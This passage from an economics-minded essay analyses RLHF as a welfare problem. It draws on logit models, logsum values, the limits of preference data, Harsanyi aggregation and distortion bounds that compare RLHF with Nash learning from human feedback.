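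### The logsum inside RLHF

At the best policy, the RLHF objective equals *λ* log *Z*(*x*), or written out,

best attainable value = *λ* log Σ *π*₀(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*λ*)

This formula is a logsum that weights each answer by its probability under the starting model. In the engine example, it gives 0.76, compared with an average reward of 0.40 before training.

The commuter's logsum is always higher than the *V* of her best option, because she can choose after she learns *ε*. The RLHF version can never exceed the highest reward, because its weights add up to one. The user also receives whatever answer the language model draws, rather than choosing one.

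The figure of 0.76 is an average reward of 0.95 minus a penalty of 0.19. Users don't bear the penalty, so even if the rewards measured welfare perfectly, the correct figure for what users gain would be 0.95.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) analyses RLHF as an "exponential tilting" of the starting model and shows that it raises welfare when the objective is stable and matches what people want. When the match is imperfect, the effect on welfare follows from the algebra of the best policy. As the developer weakens the penalty for departing from the starting model by increasing 1/*λ*, average welfare changes at a rate equal to the covariance between welfare and reward across the model's current answers. Weakening the penalty therefore helps only while higher-reward answers also tend to be better for people.

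The response with the joke has a higher fitted reward than the plain alternative but a lower average utility, so the covariance is negative from the start. A model that initially gives each response half the time has an average utility of −0.40. Training with *λ* at 0.1 raises the joke's share to 63 per cent and lowers average utility to −0.51.

Gans adds that when users have several objectives, or objectives that change, training a model towards one fixed weighting makes it less useful for other weightings. He therefore sees a case for applying preferences after training, if users can do so without too much effort.

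### Benefits from duplicates

The red bus/blue bus problem affects welfare estimates as well as predicted shares. Suppose a town has one bus service and no other transport. Its logsum is just *V*. If the company paints half the buses blue, the logit counts two options and the logsum becomes

log(exp(*V*) + exp(*V*)) = *V* + log 2

With a marginal utility of income of 0.2, the analyst would report a gain of $3.47 per trip from a coat of paint, although nobody is better off. The error again comes from giving each colour its own draw of *ε*. A nested logit reduces the false benefit to *κ* log 2 in utility terms, or 35 cents when *κ* is 0.1.

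The same error could inflate an estimate of what users gain from seeing several drafts. If two drafts have equal rewards and appeal to people for unrelated reasons, the second is worth log 2 to a user who picks between them, but it is worth almost nothing if it only replaces "caffeine" with "coffee".

The logsum in RLHF avoids this error when a duplicate only splits an answer's probability. If the starting model always gives one answer, the best attainable value is *r*. If it instead gives each of two identical answers half the time, the value is *λ* log(½ exp(*r*/*λ*) + ½ exp(*r*/*λ*)), which is still *r*.

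### What comparison data leave out

Four kinds of information help economists interpret a traveller's logsum as welfare, and the usual comparisons of AI answers include none of them.

| Needed for welfare | Travel data | Typical preference data |
|---|---|---|
| A common unit | The fare | No price |
| An outside option | Staying at home | The annotator must pick an answer |
| Consequences for the chooser | She rides the bus she picks | She moves on to the next pair |
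| A link to the people affected | The chooser is the traveller | The annotator judges on behalf of users |

We need data on the outside option to tell whether an assistant is worth having at all. Suppose people can pick answer A, pick answer B or close the window, and closing the window has a utility of zero. In one population the answers have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, so 73.6 per cent pick A, 16.4 per cent pick B and 10 per cent close the window. In another the rewards are −2.0 and −3.5, and the shares are 11.6, 2.6 and 85.8 per cent. A is 4.5 times as popular as B in both populations, so ordinary pairwise comparisons can't distinguish the two populations. But the logsum value of the two answers is 2.31 for the first population and 0.15 for the second.

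Real users do have an outside option, because they can close the window or try another company's model. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) write in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that alignment research has largely overlooked users' choice of which language model to work with.

Adding a price by paying annotators a few cents extra for picking a particular answer would not reveal what a better answer is worth, because an annotator who will never use either answer has no reason to turn down the money. A developer would learn more from users who need the answer and pay or wait longer for a better one.

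Even users' own choices may not reflect the welfare of everyone affected. Someone who asks for a persuasive letter may prefer a version that misleads the recipient. Her choice is good evidence of her own benefit but no evidence of the recipient's loss, which economists would call an externality.

### Hypothetical and real choices

Economists have measured how much people overstate what they would pay when they don't actually have to pay it. In a 2005 review of 28 studies, James Murphy and colleagues compared what people said they would pay with what they did pay under the same procedure. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 1.35. The mean was 2.60, because a few studies found very large gaps. An earlier review by John List and Craig Gallet found that people overstated values about threefold on average.

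Hypothetical answers can also understate how much people value something. In 2005, David Brownstone and Kenneth Small reviewed evidence from toll lanes in southern California. Commuters' actual use of the lanes implied they valued time saved in the morning at $20 to $40 an hour, while their answers to hypothetical questions implied less than half as much. An analyst therefore can't correct hypothetical values by dividing them all by the same number.

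In an experiment published in 2004, Jayson Lusk and Ted Schroeder found that people making hypothetical choices were more likely to say they would buy a steak than people who had to pay for what they chose. But both groups would generally pay about the same amount extra for a better steak. If this pattern held for AI answers, hypothetical comparisons would be a reasonable guide to which answer is better but a poor guide to whether either is worth paying for. A hypothetical "neither" button would then be less informative than a record of users leaving.

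None of these studies involved language models, and steak is more familiar to people than a contested political answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators sometimes have no preference to report. They cite a 1964 finding that many survey respondents, asked the same political question months apart, gave nearly random answers. They accept that an annotator who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak but real preference. But a random utility model fits this annotator just as well as one who has no preference and is swayed by the order of the answers.

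In their tests on PRISM and another data set, PluriHarms, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. So inconsistent annotators do not simply add noise that averages out. The remaining annotators aren't necessarily right, though, since people who answer consistently may also hold different views from those who don't. Consistent annotators may also interpret the same question differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one may steadily read "helpful" as "informative" while another reads it as "emotionally supportive".

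### Adding up across people

A developer who overcame these problems and knew how much each person gained from each answer would still need a rule for combining the gains. The best-known argument for adding them is a theorem about choices between lotteries that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences, and society's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Under these assumptions, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

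The second assumption makes society's utility depend only on the list of individual utilities. In a coin flip between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is the average of her utilities for the two outcomes, and by the axioms the same is true of society's. Society's utility is therefore a function of the individual utilities that preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

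Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use Harsanyi's theorem to justify weighted sums for AI systems whose decisions affect several people. But the theorem applies to utilities that describe choices between gambles, whereas a logit measures utility in units of noise. Suppose a reader's logit utilities are 4 for a long summary, 1 for a medium one and 0 for a short one. To use them in the theorem, a developer would need to know that the reader is indifferent between the medium summary and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of the long one and a three-in-four chance of the short one. Ordinary comparisons provide no evidence of that. *The Sign Estimator* appeals to a "utilitarian theorem" to motivate adding users' utilities, but acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities are for outcomes that are certain,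 not for gambles.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of her choices, but it makes her count ten times as much in an unweighted sum. Economists have argued since Lionel Robbins pressed the objection in the 1930s that we cannot tell from choices whether one person gains more than another. Converting utilities into dollars does not avoid the problem. The bus lane's gain of 0.413 is worth $2.07 to a commuter for whom a dollar brings 0.2 units of utility, and $8.26 to a commuter for whom it brings 0.05. The second commuter is likely to be richer, and adding up dollars counts her gain four times as heavily as the first commuter's.

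Shirali and colleagues reach an average by a different route. They ask which ways of combining rewards always give the same ranking of answers, whichever of the rewards consistent with people's choices the developer happens to use. Under weak conditions, only affine combinations pass, meaning weighted sums plus a constant. Max-min training fails this test because of the arbitrary constant in each group's rewards:

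| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type A's reward | 3 | 1 |
| Type B's reward | 0 | 1 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 1 |
| Lower of the two after adding 10 to both of B's rewards | 3 | 1 |

Adding the constant also reverses the ranking by Nash welfare, which is the product of people's utilities. Answer 1 has the higher average utility with or without the constant. Among affine combinations, Shirali and colleagues prefer equal weights, since unequal weights would need a strong justification.

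This argument is about what the data can support and doesn't show that max-min is unfair. It also assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If B's choices were three times as noisy as A's, B's gap of 1 would equal 3 of A's units, and answer 2 would be better on average. So the average is no better defined than max-min unless the developer assumes that a unit of noise means the same thing for everyone.

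A meaningful zero point would make some egalitarian aims possible again. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare relative to picking at random between the two options, so adding a constant to a person's utilities has no effect. A developer can then maximize total welfare subject to a limit on how far any person or group falls below that baseline. Such a limit requires comparing welfare between people unless the rule is that nobody may do worse than random, because whether someone falls below the baseline doesn't depend on the scale of her utility.

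Halpern and colleagues are more optimistic about egalitarian aims in their June 2026 survey. They report that when utility is linear in known features, two comparisons from each annotator can identify the whole distribution of types under mild conditions, and the developer can then optimize any social welfare function. The linear model avoids the problem of unknown constants by setting utility to zero when every feature is zero, but that zero point is a convention. If the developer measures length from 100 words instead of from zero, each person's utility shifts by an amount that depends on how much that person values length, and the max-min ranking can change.

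### How much average utility a method can lose

Anonymous comparisons cannot identify average utility in general, so a more modest aim is to limit how much of it is lost. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by distortion, a concept from voting theory. A method's distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces.

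This ratio is meaningful only if utilities are comparable between people. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, so a person's utilities for two answers can differ by at most 1. They also assume that everyone chooses equally consistently, so each person prefers A to B with probability σ(*τ* × (*u*(A) − *u*(B))), with the same *τ* for everyone.

If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

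(*τ*/2) × (1 + e^(−*τ*)) / (1 − e^(−*τ*))

when there are many possible answers. The square of this number is an upper limit on the distortion of RLHF without a penalty.

| *τ* | Most consistent choice possible, % | Distortion no method can avoid | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

An example with *τ* at 5 shows where the unavoidable loss comes from. About 20 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 80 per cent value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Choices between any two answers then split evenly, so the anonymous data can't distinguish the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

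Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It uses no reward model and searches for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues turn this guarantee about choices into a limit on lost utility by bounding the logistic curve between straight lines.

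The guarantee still allows the wrong choice. In the joke example, if each person's less preferred response has a utility of zero and *τ* is 5, the 70 per cent who like the joke value it at 0.2, and the 30 per cent who object value the plain alternative at 1. The average utility is 0.14 for the joke and 0.30 for the plain alternative, but Nash learning without a penalty would always tell the joke, because the joke wins 51.4 per cent of comparisons. The ratio of the two averages is 2.1, within the guaranteed 2.5. The guarantee also depends on where zero is set, since adding 1 to everyone's utilities would reduce the ratio to 1.14 without changing any choice.

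RLHF can do far worse when the developer adds a penalty for departing from the starting model. Suppose annotators mostly compare two uncommon answers, A and B, with a very popular answer, C, that the starting model almost never gives. The fitted rewards of A and B then depend mainly on how often each beats C, and hardly at all on comparisons between A and B. A small minority that strongly prefers B to C can give B the higher reward, even though A is better on average. The penalty keeps RLHF from shifting to C, so it moves almost all the probability to B. In such cases RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with *τ*, while the guarantee for Nash learning still holds.

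This construction relies on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and those the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. Their results are worst cases, so they don't show how much utility a typical reward model loses. A good average can also hide a poor result for one group, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines distortion at the group level.

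### Welfare, votes or a training signal

Some researchers treat a reward score as an approximation to welfare. This is most plausible when people want much the same thing and differ mainly in how carefully they judge, as with a factual question that has one correct answer. In that case, the usual estimate ranks answers correctly, and a developer can work on its remaining errors. Rosenfeld and Xu write that the goal of improving users' welfare motivates alignment, but that alignment research has not yet made welfare a core design principle. They want researchers to make this goal explicit, with weights that a planner chooses and defends.

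Others see reward modelling as a form of voting. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, pooled comparisons produce a score that depends on how the developer sampled the pairs, modelled the labels and chose the loss, so it is not a neutral "human preference". A vote does not require anyone to compare one person's gains with another's, and it gives people less reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a system that counts only which option each person prefers on each question can remove any benefit from misreporting, whereas people who can state how strong their preferences are may gain by overstating them.

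As a voting rule, however, a reward model has a serious defect. Every standard voting rule ranks A above B if everybody prefers A, but Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that a reward model with limited flexibility can rank B above A. Suppose all annotators rank a thorough answer of 1,100 words first, a short one of 100 words second, and a padded version of the short one, at 200 words, third. If the reward is just length times a fitted weight, the two comparisons with the long answer outweigh the comparison between the other two. The model therefore gives length a positive weight and scores the padded version above the short one, even though every annotator preferred the short one.

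A developer may also regard the score as only a training signal. McFadden's remark that analysts could use the logit without a theory of choice is consistent with this view, as is Lambert's description of the reward as a proxy. The developer would then judge the finished assistant by other evidence, such as whether its code runs or users come back. This position avoids claims that comparison data can't support, and it suits a company that mainly wants to know whether one training run went better than another.

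But it doesn't make the training neutral between people. When users disagree, raising the score still gives some of them more of what they want at the expense of others. Rosenfeld and Xu make a similar point about ordinary accuracy, since maximizing a plain average already assigns everyone a weight. In the joke example, whatever the developer calls the score, the assistant insults the same 30 per cent of people more often after training.
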